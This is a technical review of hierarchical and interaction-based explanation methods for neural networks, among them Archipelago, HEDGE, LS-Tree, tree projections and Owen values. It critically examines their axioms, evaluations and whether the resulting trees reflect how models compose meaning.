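Tsang and colleagues justify the scoring formula with axioms, which are properties they think any good score should have. Completeness for groups requires the groups' scores to sum to f(input) − f(baseline). Set attribution requires that if f is a sum of functions that each use a separate group of features, each group's score is the value of its own function. For f = x₁x₂ + x₃, the group {x₁, x₂} should get x₁x₂ and the group {x₃} should get x₃.

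The proof assumes that the groups don't overlap or interact, so f is a constant plus one function gᵢ for each group. When the baseline replaces everything outside group i, all the other functions take their baseline values, which cancel in the subtraction. This leaves gᵢ(input) − gᵢ(baseline), and the sum of these differences over all groups is the total change in f. Set attribution also requires a baseline at which each group's function is zero.

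Completeness depends on the groups not interacting with one another. If only the strongest pair from "not very good" is grouped, the group scores are −2 and 0, which add up to −2 instead of −1. The missing +1 is the interaction between "very" and "good", which are now in different groups. Making the whole phrase one group restores completeness but doesn't show how the words combine. In a long sentence where most words interact at least slightly, a user has to choose between scores that don't quite add up and a single group containing almost everything.

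The paper's appendix also shows that occluding a group satisfies completeness under the same condition and gives exactly the same score as scoring the group alone, gᵢ(input) − gᵢ(baseline). The two methods differ only when a group interacts with its surroundings. "Very good" scores 3 alone and 0 by occlusion, but the proof doesn't apply there because "not" interacts with the phrase. The axioms therefore provide no basis for choosing between the methods when their scores differ.

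Other scoring methods fail set attribution for different reasons. Tsang and colleagues test several on

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₃ + 1) + ReLU(x₂) + 1

where the axiom requires {x₁, x₃} to get ReLU(x₁ + x₃ + 1). The Shapley interaction index and the Shapley Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues subtract the separate effects of x₁ and x₃, and no baseline makes the result equal the required value for every input. Contextual decomposition fails because it divides the constant 1 between the groups. Integrated gradients can satisfy the axiom if one adds up the scores within each group.

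*Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) compares nine methods on six axioms. In its table, only Archipelago satisfies all six. Contextual decomposition and SCD satisfy none, and SOC satisfies only the requirement that models with identical outputs get identical explanations. The table is a weak basis for ranking the methods. A note suggests that some methods are marked as failing only because their inventors hadn't examined the axioms. The table also marks SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, as failing linearity and symmetry, although these are among the properties that define the Shapley value.

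### Are two contexts enough?

A thorough search would test each pair of features in every possible context, which for 40 features means 2³⁸ contexts per pair. Archipelago uses only two because it assumes that, in any set of more than three features, a mixture of actual and baseline values never produces an interaction among all of them. Tsang and colleagues defend this assumption with the text "bad terrible awful horrible movie". If a meaningless token replaces "awful", they see no reason for the model to respond specially to the combination of that token and the remaining words.

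That is reasonable if the blank token carries no information for the model. But models rarely see half-blank sentences in training, and the earlier experiment with reversed labels showed that a network can respond oddly to fragments.

To test the pair detection, Tsang and colleagues built four functions of 40 features with known interactions. They measured performance with the AUC, the chance that an interacting pair ranks above a non-interacting one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

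| Function | Archipelago | Shapley interaction index | Shapley Taylor index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products of pairs | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Two switches, each needing 20 features at their actual values | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same, but one switch needs baseline values | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| One switch mixing two actual values and one baseline value, and one needing 20 actual values | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

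A switch here is a term that equals 1 when all its features have the required values and −1 otherwise. Two features of a 20-feature switch show an interaction only if the other 18 have the required values. If each feature were present or absent at random, that would happen once in 262,144 contexts. Archipelago always detects the interaction because one of its two contexts sets all the other features to those values.

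The perfect scores are therefore less impressive, since they confirm only that the method works when its assumption holds. Tsang and colleagues chose functions whose interactions suit the two contexts, and the only mixed interaction involves three features, which the assumption allows. A switch that needed ten actual values and ten baseline values would violate the assumption and could not be detected in either context.

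They checked the assumption on BERT and on ResNet152, an image network, by adding more random contexts. Going from one context to two changed the list of top pairs considerably, but adding a third changed it much less. This is some evidence that two contexts find most of the interactions that a few more would find. The check can't rule out interactions that appear only in rare combinations, since a handful of random contexts would also miss those.

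### The strength of an interaction is not the score of a group

Archipelago's most useful contribution is to separate a group's interaction from its total score, which earlier work had often treated as one number. Suppose a sentiment model scores "bad" at −2, "awful" at −2.5 and the two together at −3. The interaction is −3 + 2 + 2.5 = +1.5, because the second word lowers the score by less than it would alone. A method that reports the interaction as the pair's score would mark "bad, awful" as positive, although the pair makes the review more negative. Tsang and colleagues found a real example of this, in which the Shapley Taylor index gave the same two words a positive score.

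They therefore use the interaction only to decide which features to group, and show the group's total effect, here −3. On BERT, these totals correlated at 0.836 with human ratings of SST phrases, compared with 0.794 for SOC, 0.639 for occlusion and 0.286 for the Shapley Taylor index. The comparison covered only the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores, where the sign is easiest to get right. It is also weak evidence against the Shapley Taylor index, which isn't meant to measure the total sentiment of a phrase.

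A drawback of the separation is that a reader who sees only −3 for "bad, awful" can't tell whether the words reinforce each other, overlap or simply add up. The reader could find out by subtracting the separate words' scores from −3, but Archipelago's single set of groups, unlike a tree, doesn't include those scores.

### Letting distant words join

HEDGE's restriction to unbroken spans is a larger problem for tasks that compare two texts. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, the decisive words were "has a" in one sentence and "available" in the other. A tree that merges only adjacent words can't group these until the last few merges, when the group already contains nearly all the words. Ju and colleagues add that transformers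 compute the relations between all words in parallel, so their design doesn't favour adjacent words.

Their method, HE, works from the bottom up and can merge any two groups. It measures how much removing each group changes the other's score:

φ(a, b) = |A(a) − A(a without b)| + |A(b) − A(b without a)|

where A is any attribution method and "without" means that the other group is missing from the text. If A is leave-one-out, both terms equal the size of the interaction with all the other words present. For "not very good", this gives 6 for "not" and "good", 2 for "very" and "good" and 0 for "not" and "very". HE therefore merges "not" and "good" first, like Archipelago.

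The absolute values also fix another fault in HEDGE, which always cuts where the signed interaction value is lowest. If two spans strongly weaken each other's support for the predicted class, their interaction is strongly negative, so HEDGE ranks the point between them as the best place to cut. Ju and colleagues point out that this ignores interactions in which features reduce each other's effect.

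They tested HE on BERT by removing or masking the top 10% or 20% of words. Unlike the deletion test for HEDGE, theirs used group scores, dividing each group's score equally among its words. Averaged over SST-2 and MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the probability of the predicted class fell by 62.8 percentage points with HE. It fell by 56.2 with LIME, 54.7 with HEDGE, 52.5 with leave-one-out and 47.9 with ACD.

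Ju and colleagues also tested the effect of grouping separately from scoring, which few others in this field do. They kept the scoring method fixed and compared free merging, merging of neighbours only, and random merging. After they masked the top-ranked words, accuracy fell fastest with free merging, on both datasets and at every percentage of masked words. Merging neighbours came second, and random merging helped slightly on SST-2 but not on MNLI. This is good evidence that merging only neighbours misses something the model uses. A bottom-up method also beat HEDGE, which weakens the case for working from the top, but the two methods differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle the dispute.

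Free merging makes the trees harder to read. A group such as "has a … buffet … available" isn't a phrase, and the tree's lines would cross if drawn above the sentence. Ju and colleagues show only the newly merged group at each level. HE also needs about 3n² runs of the model for n words, or 1,200 for a twenty-word sentence, though storing earlier outputs roughly halves this number.

### Cutting the running time

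*PE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) aims to build such trees faster. Its method, Poincaré Explanation (PE), took an average of 2.2 seconds per Yelp review, compared with 16.2 for HE with leave-one-out, 20.4 for HE with LIME and 70.3 for HEDGE. It saves time by computing a weight for each pair of words and repeatedly merging the pair with the lowest weight, much as one would build the shortest road network connecting a set of towns. The number of steps grows roughly as n² log n, compared with n³ for HE and HEDGE.

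PE scores a pair of words on three things: how much the output drops when both are missing, how close they are in meaning, and how deep they are in the sentence's grammatical tree. It gets the last two by projecting BERT's word vectors into hyperbolic space, a curved space with room for branching structures because distances grow quickly towards its edge. It learns the projection for meaning from the class labels and the one for grammar from parsed sentences.

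Two of these shortcuts weaken the explanation. Chen and colleagues describe the drop in output as an estimate of the Shapley value, but their formula compares only the full text with the text without the word. This is the leave-one-out method, whose scores differed widely from the Shapley values in the worked example. Chen and colleagues also argue that larger sets of words already reflect the contributions of smaller ones, which is not true when words cancel each other out.

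The other shortcut adds information from outside the prediction. In a question about the temperature at the centre of the earth, changing the weight of the grammar term changed which words PE grouped together, although the classifier stayed the same. Chen and colleagues prefer the version with grammar because they find its tree more convincing, but a tree that partly follows a parser may look plausible even if the classifier ignores grammar.

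PE did well in deletion tests. On short film reviews, removing its top words lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.328, against 0.135 for the best of the other methods. As with HEDGE, these tests used rankings of single words, so they don't evaluate the trees. The word scores also include the distance to the predicted class and the grammatical depth, with weights chosen by a search over several settings.

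### From superpixels to sets of pixels

For images, Archipelago's groups can't be finer than the superpixels it starts with. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) builds groups from single pixels instead. A segmentation model first divides the image into regions. Within a region, H-Sets starts from the pixel with the highest integrated-gradients score and adds pixels that interact with it, up to 2,000 for ordinary photographs. It detects interactions from the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which shows how the effect of changing one pixel depends on another. A ReLU's second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so H-Sets replaces ReLUs with a smooth approximation during this step. It usually produces five sets of pixels, with no levels above or below them.

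Mehrotra and colleagues tested the method on four networks, using ImageNet and CUB, a collection of bird photographs. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels with values estimated from their surroundings and measured the loss of accuracy. A larger loss suggests a more faithful explanation. MoXI, another method in the comparison, scores patches of the image together.

| Method | ImageNet | CUB | Seconds per ImageNet image |
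|---|---|---|---|
| H-Sets | 0.26–0.38 | 0.60–0.65 | 16.1–46.5 |
| MoXI | 0.19–0.35 | 0.55–0.59 | 10.0–20.5 |
| Archipelago | 0.21–0.32 | 0.06–0.55 | 7.6–13.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.06–0.30 | 0.56–0.61 | 0.1–0.3 |

H-Sets had the highest score on every network but was slower than Archipelago on all of them. On the bird photographs, its lead over integrated gradients was small, even though integrated gradients ignores interactions and takes a fraction of a second. Starting from random pixels lowered the scores for all eight combinations of network and dataset, by as much as 0.15. Changing the minimum strength of an interaction from 0.1 to 0.8 made hardly any difference. Mehrotra and colleagues see this as a sign of robustness, but the two results together suggest that much of the method's success comes from using integrated gradients to choose where to start.

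H-Sets scores groups in a way that makes it less useful than earlier methods for studying reversals. It takes the absolute value of each gradient, so a group's score can never be negative. Its axioms also require that a group score at least as high as any of its parts, and that two separate groups together score at least as high as the sum of their individual scores. Under these rules, a patch can't count as evidence against a class, and adding a patch can't weaken the evidence from another. Applied to text, the same rules would require "not very good" to score at least as high as "very good".

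## Whether the trees match how the model composes meaning

A tree of scores describes how a network's output changes when groups of words are present, missing or replaced. The network need not combine the words in the tree's order, or form the tree's phrases at all. The invented scores for "not very good" show why. Let n, v and g be 1 when "not", "very" and "good" are present and 0 when they are missing. Then the formula

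score = −n + 2g + vg − 3ng

reproduces all eight scores. One network could work out "very good" first, as 2g + vg, and then bring in "not". Another could work out "not good" first, as −n + 2g − 3ng, and then add vg. The two networks give the same output for every subset of the words, so HEDGE, Archipelago and any other method that sees only outputs must produce the same tree for both. Read as a record of the order of computation, that tree is wrong about at least one of them.

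A tree of scores depends on both the sentence and the network, so it can differ from the sentence's parse tree, which is the same whichever network processes the sentence. The network's internal computation may not be a tree at all, since a transformer passes information between all the words at every layer.

### Phrases supplied by a parser

Some methods avoid searching for groups by taking them from a parser. Chen and Jordan (2019), in *LS-Tree*, argue that people are unlikely to accept arbitrary combinations of words as an explanation. They run the model once on each phrase in the parse, with padding in place of the other words. If v(S) is the change in the log probability of the chosen class compared with padding alone, the word scores ψ are the numbers that minimise

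Σ [ v(S) − Σ ψᵢ ]²

where the outer sum runs over the words and phrases in the parse and the inner sum over the words in S. This is ordinary least squares, which gives the method its name.

Suppose the parser joins "very" to "good" first. With the invented scores, the best fit gives "not" −2, "very" 0 and "good" 2. LS-Tree scores an interaction by comparing the fit before and after including a phrase. Including "very good" raises the word scores by a total of ⅔, and including the whole phrase then lowers them by 1⅔. The signs correctly show a strengthening and a reversal. Both changes are smaller in size than the ordinary interactions of +1 and −3, because the fit spreads the error over several phrases.

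Chen and Jordan justify the fit by relating it to the Banzhaf value. Like the Shapley value, this averages a feature's marginal effect over all sets of the other features, but it weights every set equally. They state that the fit would produce this value if it used all possible groups of words instead of only the parser's. That is true only if the fit includes a constant term, which their formula omits. For example, if two words score 1 together and 0 otherwise, each has a Banzhaf value of ½, but the formula gives each ⅓.

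On SST, the word scores correlated with a linear model's coefficients at an average of 0.591 for a convolutional network, 0.580 for an LSTM and 0.465 for BERT. Chen and Jordan conclude that BERT departs furthest from a linear model. But an odd response to heavily padded text could also lower the correlation, and the method cannot separate the two causes. In one review, the strongest interaction in BERT's tree was where "funny" joins "but perilously slight", which suggests that BERT's prediction reflected the contrast marked by "but".

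A score on a parser's phrase is informative even if the model never uses that phrase, because it measures how the model responds to the words in it. If a model only added up fixed word scores, the interaction would be zero at every phrase, and a reader could conclude that the model ignores the grammar. A non-zero interaction shows only that some words in one part of the phrase affect some words in the other. Those words may not form a phrase in the parse, as with "not" and "good", which cause the reversal in the invented example.

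### Directional gradients

Integrated Directional Gradients (IDG), which Sikdar and colleagues introduced in 2021, also relies on a parser. Ballestero Ribó (2025), in *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients*, sets out the computation:

1. Move in a straight line from the baseline to the input, as in integrated gradients. For each word or phrase in the parse, accumulate the slope of the output in the direction in which all its inputs change together.
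2. Take the absolute value and divide it by the total for all the words and phrases. The result is the group's dividend.
3. Score each phrase by adding its own dividend to those of all the smaller phrases and words inside it.

The full sentence therefore always scores 1, and a phrase can never score less than its parts. A separate sign, taken from step 1, shows whether the group supports the predicted class.

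Ballestero Ribó describes the dividend as a measure of the interaction within a group. The formula does not bear this out. A slope in a combined direction is a weighted sum of the slopes in the single directions, so step 1 gives

IDG(S) = Σ IGᵢ / ‖x_S − x′_S‖

where the sum runs over the inputs in S, IGᵢ is the integrated gradient of input i, and the denominator is the length of the change in those inputs from baseline to actual value. Everything in this expression comes from single-feature scores. For the function x₁ + x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the two variables do not interact. IDG nevertheless gives each a dividend of 0.29 and the pair a further 0.41. A large dividend is therefore no evidence that a model combines the words of a phrase.

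Ballestero Ribó tested the method on a BERT classifier that separates hateful from normal social media posts with 90.3% accuracy. One test removed the text with the highest scores and measured how much the predicted class's probability fell. Another kept only that text and measured how much of the probability remained. Both results are averages over all possible cut-off scores, and higher is better. The last column shows how well the scores pick out words that human annotators had highlighted.

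| Method | Removing top-scoring text | Keeping only top-scoring text | Match with human highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, words | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients, words | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| IDG, words | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| IDG, phrases | 0.13 | 0.72 | – |

For single words, IDG was the most plausible of the three methods and the least faithful. Its phrase scores did about as well as SHAP's word scores, which Ballestero Ribó takes as a sign that IDG captures dependencies between words. But no other method in this comparison scored phrases, and removing a phrase takes out several words at once. The phrase averages give less weight to levels of the tree with long phrases, but a fairer control would be to remove random runs of words as long as the phrases. Without that control, the result does not show that the model relies on the parser's phrases.

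### Do words interact along grammatical lines?

A method that takes its phrases from a parser cannot test whether a network follows the grammar. For that, the interactions have to come from the network first and the comparison with the parse afterwards. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMS Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, did this for an LSTM trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. They used contextual decomposition to extract the part of the hidden state that comes from a set of words, and defined the interdependence of two sets A and B as

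‖h(A and B) − h(A) − h(B)‖ / ‖h(A and B)‖

The numerator is the size of the full interaction, computed with the same subtraction that Murdoch and colleagues used for negation. Here the subtraction uses the hidden state instead of a class score, so it needs no sentiment labels. The denominator corrects for the overall size of the state.

Saphra and Lopez computed this for pairs of words in sentences with known grammatical links. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", "trick" is one link away from "questions", two from "asked" and four from "the". Words close together interact more regardless of grammar, so Saphra and Lopez compared only pairs the same number of words apart. They also separated open word classes, such as nouns, from closed ones, such as prepositions. Within these groups, interdependence generally fell as the number of links between the words grew, most clearly for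 words far apart in the sentence.

This is evidence about the network's internal state, produced without the parser, but it depends on contextual decomposition dividing that state correctly. Saphra and Lopez point out that although the parts add up almost exactly to the whole, the method may still assign a joint effect to the wrong part, and their measure consists entirely of joint effects. The average can also fall even if the strongest interactions in many individual sentences don't follow the grammar.

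### Learning short sequences first

In the same paper, Saphra and Lopez ask how such a pattern could arise in an LSTM, which reads strictly from left to right. They suspected that networks learn short sequences first and then use them to learn longer ones. To test this, they generated a million symbols of random text from a vocabulary of 1,000 and inserted 1,000 instances of a pattern like "either … or", made up of an opening symbol, a fixed number of other symbols, and a closing symbol.

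In one version of the data, the symbols in between were random. In the other, they came from a list of 100 fixed sequences, each of which also appeared about 1,000 times elsewhere in the text, so the network could learn these sequences separately from the rule.

Networks trained on the familiar sequences learned to predict the closing symbol sooner, but only when one of those sequences came before it. When new sequences came between the opening and closing symbols, these networks failed, while the networks trained on random sequences succeeded. Saphra and Lopez used contextual decomposition to isolate the opening symbol's contribution, and found that the networks trained on familiar sequences had linked it to the closing symbol earlier than the others, which suggests that they had not merely memorised whole strings. The opening symbol's interdependence with the sequence after it was also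 much higher in these networks, and rose during training. Saphra and Lopez conclude that the networks used the familiar sequences as scaffolding for the longer rule.

Familiar sequences could also speed up learning because they are easy to predict, so they produce smaller errors, which are less likely to drown out the signal from the closing symbol. Saphra and Lopez acknowledge this effect but argue from the interdependence results that it isn't the full explanation. The experiment is good evidence that short patterns shape how an LSTM learns longer ones. But learning short patterns first is compatible with several ways of processing a complete sentence, and random symbols with one level of nesting are very different from English.

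### Trees of interactions compared with parses

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, build whole trees from interactions and then compare them with a parser's. Their interaction benefit treats a group S as a single player in the Shapley calculation and subtracts what its members would earn separately:

B(S) = φ(S as one player) − Σ φ(a, with the rest of S missing)

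Treated as one player, "very good" has a Shapley value of 1.5, the average of its contributions without "not" (3) and with it (0). When the other word is missing, "very" has a value of 0 and "good" has a value of 0.5, so the benefit of joining them is 1.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 1. The benefit of joining "not" and "very" is 0.

The method starts from single words and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair with the highest ratio of benefit to a total that includes the pair's interactions with its own neighbours and the separate Shapley values of its two parts, all as absolute values. For "very" and "good" this ratio is 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.4, against 0 for "not" and "very", so the tree is (not)(very good). Unlike HEDGE's, this method's choice between the two possible trees does not change with the class being explained.

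Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 2,048 logical functions of 11 variables, each made of ANDs and ORs in two levels. They used the F1 score to compare the groups in each tree with the true groups. A perfect score was impossible because the method always merges two groups at a time, while a true group could have more than two parts.

| Method | F1, ANDs in first level | F1, ORs in first level |
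|---|---|---|
| Interaction trees | 45.0 | 45.6 |
| HEDGE | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| Merging by size of pairwise Shapley interaction | 29.8 | 29.7 |

HEDGE recovered almost every true group in half of the functions and none in the other half. Two variables joined by OR have a negative interaction, since the second adds nothing once the first is true, so HEDGE tends to separate them. Ju and colleagues later pointed out this fault. The correct groups are known in this test, which is rare in this field. The test shows that the method can recover the structure of a formula from its outputs, but a network could compute the same function without computing each bracketed part as an intermediate step.

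Zhang and colleagues used F1 to measure how closely their trees for real networks matched a parser's trees. Some networks classified sentiment (SST-2), and others judged whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). A right-branching tree splits off the first word, then the second, and so on, regardless of the network.

| Source of the tree | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 36.1 | 17.7 |
| ELMo | 15.4 | 16.7 |
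| Convolutional network | 15.2 | 11.7 |
| LSTM | 12.7 | 29.1 |
| Transformer | 3.5 | 23.5 |
| Random tree | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Right-branching tree | 60.5 | 47.4 |

Every network's trees matched the parser's less closely than the right-branching tree did, and several networks' trees matched no better than chance. BERT did clearly better than chance only on the grammar task, where phrase structure should matter most. Zhang and colleagues infer that the networks' logic differs greatly from human knowledge of language.

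That may be too strong. Most words in a film review carry no sentiment, so their interactions are probably close to zero, and small errors in the Shapley estimates could decide which of them merge first. Low agreement would then be weak evidence about the few merges that affect the prediction. The method also merges only neighbours. Zhang and colleagues checked whether a more distant pair would have been a better choice for each of the first five merges, and found one in at most 3% of cases for BERT but in 6% to 19% for the LSTM. The BERT figure seems at odds with the finding by Ju and colleagues that merging without this restriction explained BERT better, although the two studies measured interactions differently.

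### Phrases in a transformer's vectors

Looking inside the network gives another way to find its phrases. If a network builds a sentence strictly from the bottom up, its internal vector for "very good" depends only on those two words and is the same after "not" as after "the film was". Jin and colleagues imposed this condition on phrase scores. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, instead measure how nearly a transformer meets it:

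1. Run the transformer on the sentence and add up the final vectors of the words in a phrase.
2. Run it again, blocking attention from the phrase to the words outside it, and add up the vectors again.
3. Measure the distance between the two sums. A small distance means that the phrase's vector hardly depends on its context.
4. Cut the sentence where the two resulting parts have the smallest total distance, then cut each part in the same way.

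Murty and colleagues call the result a tree projection. They prove that some tree-structured network, which computes each phrase's vector from its two halves, can approximate the transformer with a total error no larger than the sum of the distances in the tree. The proof assumes a network with enough parameters to output exactly the vectors from step 2. Such a network could memorise a vector for every phrase in the data. A small distance therefore shows that the transformer represents a phrase independently of its surroundings, but not that it computed the phrase's vector from those two halves. Murty and colleagues say that their account is functional and that the transformer's attention need not look like a tree.

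They trained eight small transformers on three tasks. COGS turns generated English sentences into logical forms, GeoQuery does the same with questions about American geography, and M-PCFGSET involves carrying out nested operations on lists. Seven of the eight transformers became more tree-like during training. On COGS and M-PCFGSET, the trees also moved closer to the correct parses, but their final agreement with those parses was less impressive.

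| Source of the tree | COGS | M-PCFGSET | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree projection | 75.6 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Right-branching tree | 75.2 | 58.1 | 69.7 |
| Random tree | 44.9 | 26.8 | 41.0 |

The tree projections did better than random trees on all three tasks but worse than right-branching trees on two, even with some help from the correct parses, which Murty and colleagues used to choose the layer where the blocking starts and the stage of training to evaluate.

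A different experiment supports the trees better because it does not involve a parser. Murty and colleagues added noise to one word and measured the change in another word's vector. In six of the eight models, noise in a word from the same phrase of the tree had a larger effect than noise in an equally distant word outside the phrase. With phrases from random trees, the two effects were similar. On COGS and GeoQuery, how tree-like a network was at a given stage of training also predicted its accuracy on new combinations of familiar parts. It correlated with that accuracy more strongly than ordinary test accuracy did.

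It is unclear whether any of this applies to large language models. When Murty and colleagues trained five small models to fill in missing words, as BERT does, only two became more tree-like and none moved closer to the grammar. They suggest that the small amount of training data may be responsible.

### Nested structure among the neurons

Two studies from 2025 look for nested structure in the activity of neurons, without building a tree for each sentence. In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) trained small recurrent networks, which read one item at a time, to predict the next letter of artificial text. They reduced each neuron's activity to a few discrete levels, so that the network's activity at each step became a short string of symbols. They then repeatedly merged strings that often occurred in succession into larger units, called chunks.

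Wu and colleagues created nested text by joining pairs of existing words into new ones over several rounds. More rounds led to more and longer chunks, which they interpret as a sign that the network had internalised the nesting. But more rounds also produce more and longer words, and a network that memorised them as a plain list could show the same growth. Comparing nested and unnested vocabularies of the same size would distinguish between the two explanations.

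Their interventions are more convincing because they show that the recorded states affect the output. Replacing a network's hidden state with one recorded at another point in a sequence changed its next letter as expected. In Llama 3, a large language model, setting groups of neurons to their typical values for "cheese" or "cake" steered the text towards that subject. However, the Llama evidence concerns single words and the typical course of a story, not phrases nested within a sentence.

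Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, studied the layers of language models that process each word's vector separately. They collected the neurons' activity over many texts in a table A and approximated it as a product:

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a pattern of neurons that tend to be active together. The entries of Y, which are never negative, give how strongly each pattern contributes at each word. Factorising Z again with fewer columns yields broader patterns. In GPT-2 Small, patterns for single days of the week merged first into one for the weekend and others for parts of the working week, then into one for days in general.

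In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the neurons common to all seven days raised the logit of every day's name by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered most of the others. Shafran and colleagues also tested broader sets of concepts in two larger models. In Llama 3.1, the broad patterns promoted 46% of the words that the narrow patterns below them promoted most, compared with 5% for unrelated patterns. In Gemma 2, the figures were 37% and 0%. Some overlap is inevitable because the factorisation expresses the narrow patterns as mixtures of the broad ones, so comparing them with unrelated patterns is a weak test.

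The weekday experiment is good evidence that the model uses a hierarchy of categories, in which Sunday is a kind of day. Phrases have a different structure, since "very" is a part of "very good" rather than a kind of it. A network could organise its concepts into categories and still process "not very good" in any order.

### What would settle the question

Input-side trees have the advantage of measuring the prediction itself. If "not" reverses the score of "very good" in such a tree, the model's output responds to those inputs that way, however the model computes it internally. Internal evidence can distinguish networks with identical outputs, but the structure it reveals may not affect the prediction. For example, a tree projection compares vectors without checking whether the output depends on their differences.

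Showing that a network forms "very good" before applying "not" would require finding an internal state that represents the phrase, replacing it with the state for "very bad", and checking that the output changes as it does when the words themselves change. The same test should fail for "not good". Wu et al. and Shafran et al. intervened in similar ways on letters, words and categories, and circuit discovery applies such interventions to a network's components. None of the sentence-tree studies described here tested the phrases in a tree this way.

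## Trees chosen before scoring: Owen values for images

LS-Tree uses a parser to group the words in a text, but images have no grammar to parse. Several methods instead divide an image into a tree of nested regions by geometry or colour, usually without using the network. They then distribute the network's output down the tree with the Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen published in 1977. It extends the Shapley value to players who have already formed groups, such as cartels or political parties. It first divides the total among the groups, then divides each group's share among its members.

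### Sharing credit in two steps

A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all the orders in which the features could arrive. The Owen value uses only those orders in which the members of each group arrive one directly after another, as *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains. Suppose there are m groups, and feature i belongs to a group of b features. He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, write its value as

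Owᵢ = Σ Σ [ |R|! (m − |R| − 1)! / m! ] × [ |S|! (b − |S| − 1)! / b! ] × [ v(Q ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ S) ]

The first sum runs over every set R of other groups, and Q contains all the features in the groups in R. The second sum runs over every set S of other features in i's group. So when i is added, every other group is entirely present or entirely absent, but i's own group can be partly present. The two fractions are Shapley weights, one for a game among the m groups and one for a game among the b members of i's group.

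Owen derived the value from five axioms. Three are completeness, additivity across games, and zero credit for a feature that never changes the output. The other two are symmetry axioms, which require equal credit for interchangeable features in the same group and equal total credit for interchangeable groups, however many features each group contains.

Suppose a model outputs 1 only if features 1, 2 and 3 are all present. The last of the three to be added then gets all the credit.

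| Order of arrival | Feature that gets the credit | Allowed if 1 and 2 form a group? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | yes |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 | yes |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | yes |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | no |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | no |

Without groups, each feature comes last in two of the six orders and gets ⅓. Grouping features 1 and 2 leaves four orders, which Wiese (2010) lists in *Applied cooperative game theory*. Feature 3 comes last in two of these four and gets ½, while features 1 and 2 each come last in one and get ¼.

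The pair's total has fallen from ⅔ to ½, although the model is the same. Economists call this the Harsanyi paradox, in which players who all need one another do better by bargaining separately than as a group. It happens here because the Owen value treats groups symmetrically, and the pair and feature 3 are equally indispensable, so they receive equal shares. In *The axiomatic approach to three values in games with coalition structure*, Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga (2008) compare the Owen value with two alternatives that weight each group by its size. Both would give the pair ⅔ in this example.

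### Which scores the tree can change

He and colleagues also give a second formula for the Owen value, which shows exactly where the grouping matters:

Owᵢ = Σ λ(T) / (kᵢ × m_T)

The sum runs over every set T that contains i. For a set of two or more features, λ(T) is the alternating-sign interaction defined earlier, and for a single feature, it is that feature's separate effect. Here kᵢ is the number of features in T that belong to i's group, and m_T is the number of groups with at least one feature in T. The Shapley value divides λ(T) by the size of T instead.

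For an interaction between two features, kᵢ is 2 and m_T is 1 if they are in the same group, and kᵢ is 1 and m_T is 2 if they are in different groups. The product is 2 either way, so each feature gets half of the interaction. The grouping can change the scores only where three or more features interact. In the example above, the product is 4 for features 1 and 2 but 2 for feature 3.

In the invented scores for "not very good", words interact only in pairs, so every possible tree gives the three words their Shapley values. Owen values are additive, so a region's score is the sum of its pixels' scores. Unlike ACD's trees, a tree of Owen values therefore cannot show a reversal. Its main use is to make it feasible to compute scores for single pixels.

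### Many levels and the saving in cost

Groups can contain smaller groups, and the same rule then applies at each level. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, derive a recursive formula for trees that split every region in two:

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ½ Ωᵢ(Q ∪ T₂, T₁) + ½ Ωᵢ(Q, T₁)

Here T is a region with parts T₁ and T₂, pixel i lies in T₁, and Q contains the pixels already present outside T. The formula averages i's score with and without T₂ present. The calculation starts with the whole image as T and an empty Q. If the tree doesn't split T, each pixel in T gets an equal share of v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q). For regions with more than two parts, the formula averages over every set of the other parts, using Shapley weights.

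The many-level version is also called the Winter value, after the economist who introduced it in 1989. *Precedence-Constrained Winter Value for Effective Graph Data Valuation* (2024) defines it using the orderings that keep every group together at every level.

In a tree with two-way splits, each split that separates the members of an interaction divides the interaction's credit in half. Three interacting features always get ½, ¼ and ¼ of the credit. Four get either ¼ each or ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, depending on the tree.

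The tree reduces the number of evaluations by ruling out some combinations of features. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2025), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, give an example with 50 features, for which exact Shapley values require 2⁵⁰ evaluations, about 1.1 quadrillion. If the features form two groups of five subgroups with five features each, they multiply the numbers of subsets at the three levels and get 2² × 2⁵ × 2⁵ = 2¹² = 4,096. This is the right order of magnitude. A direct count gives 1,024 evaluations for one feature and 9,724 for all 50, since many evaluations are used for several features.

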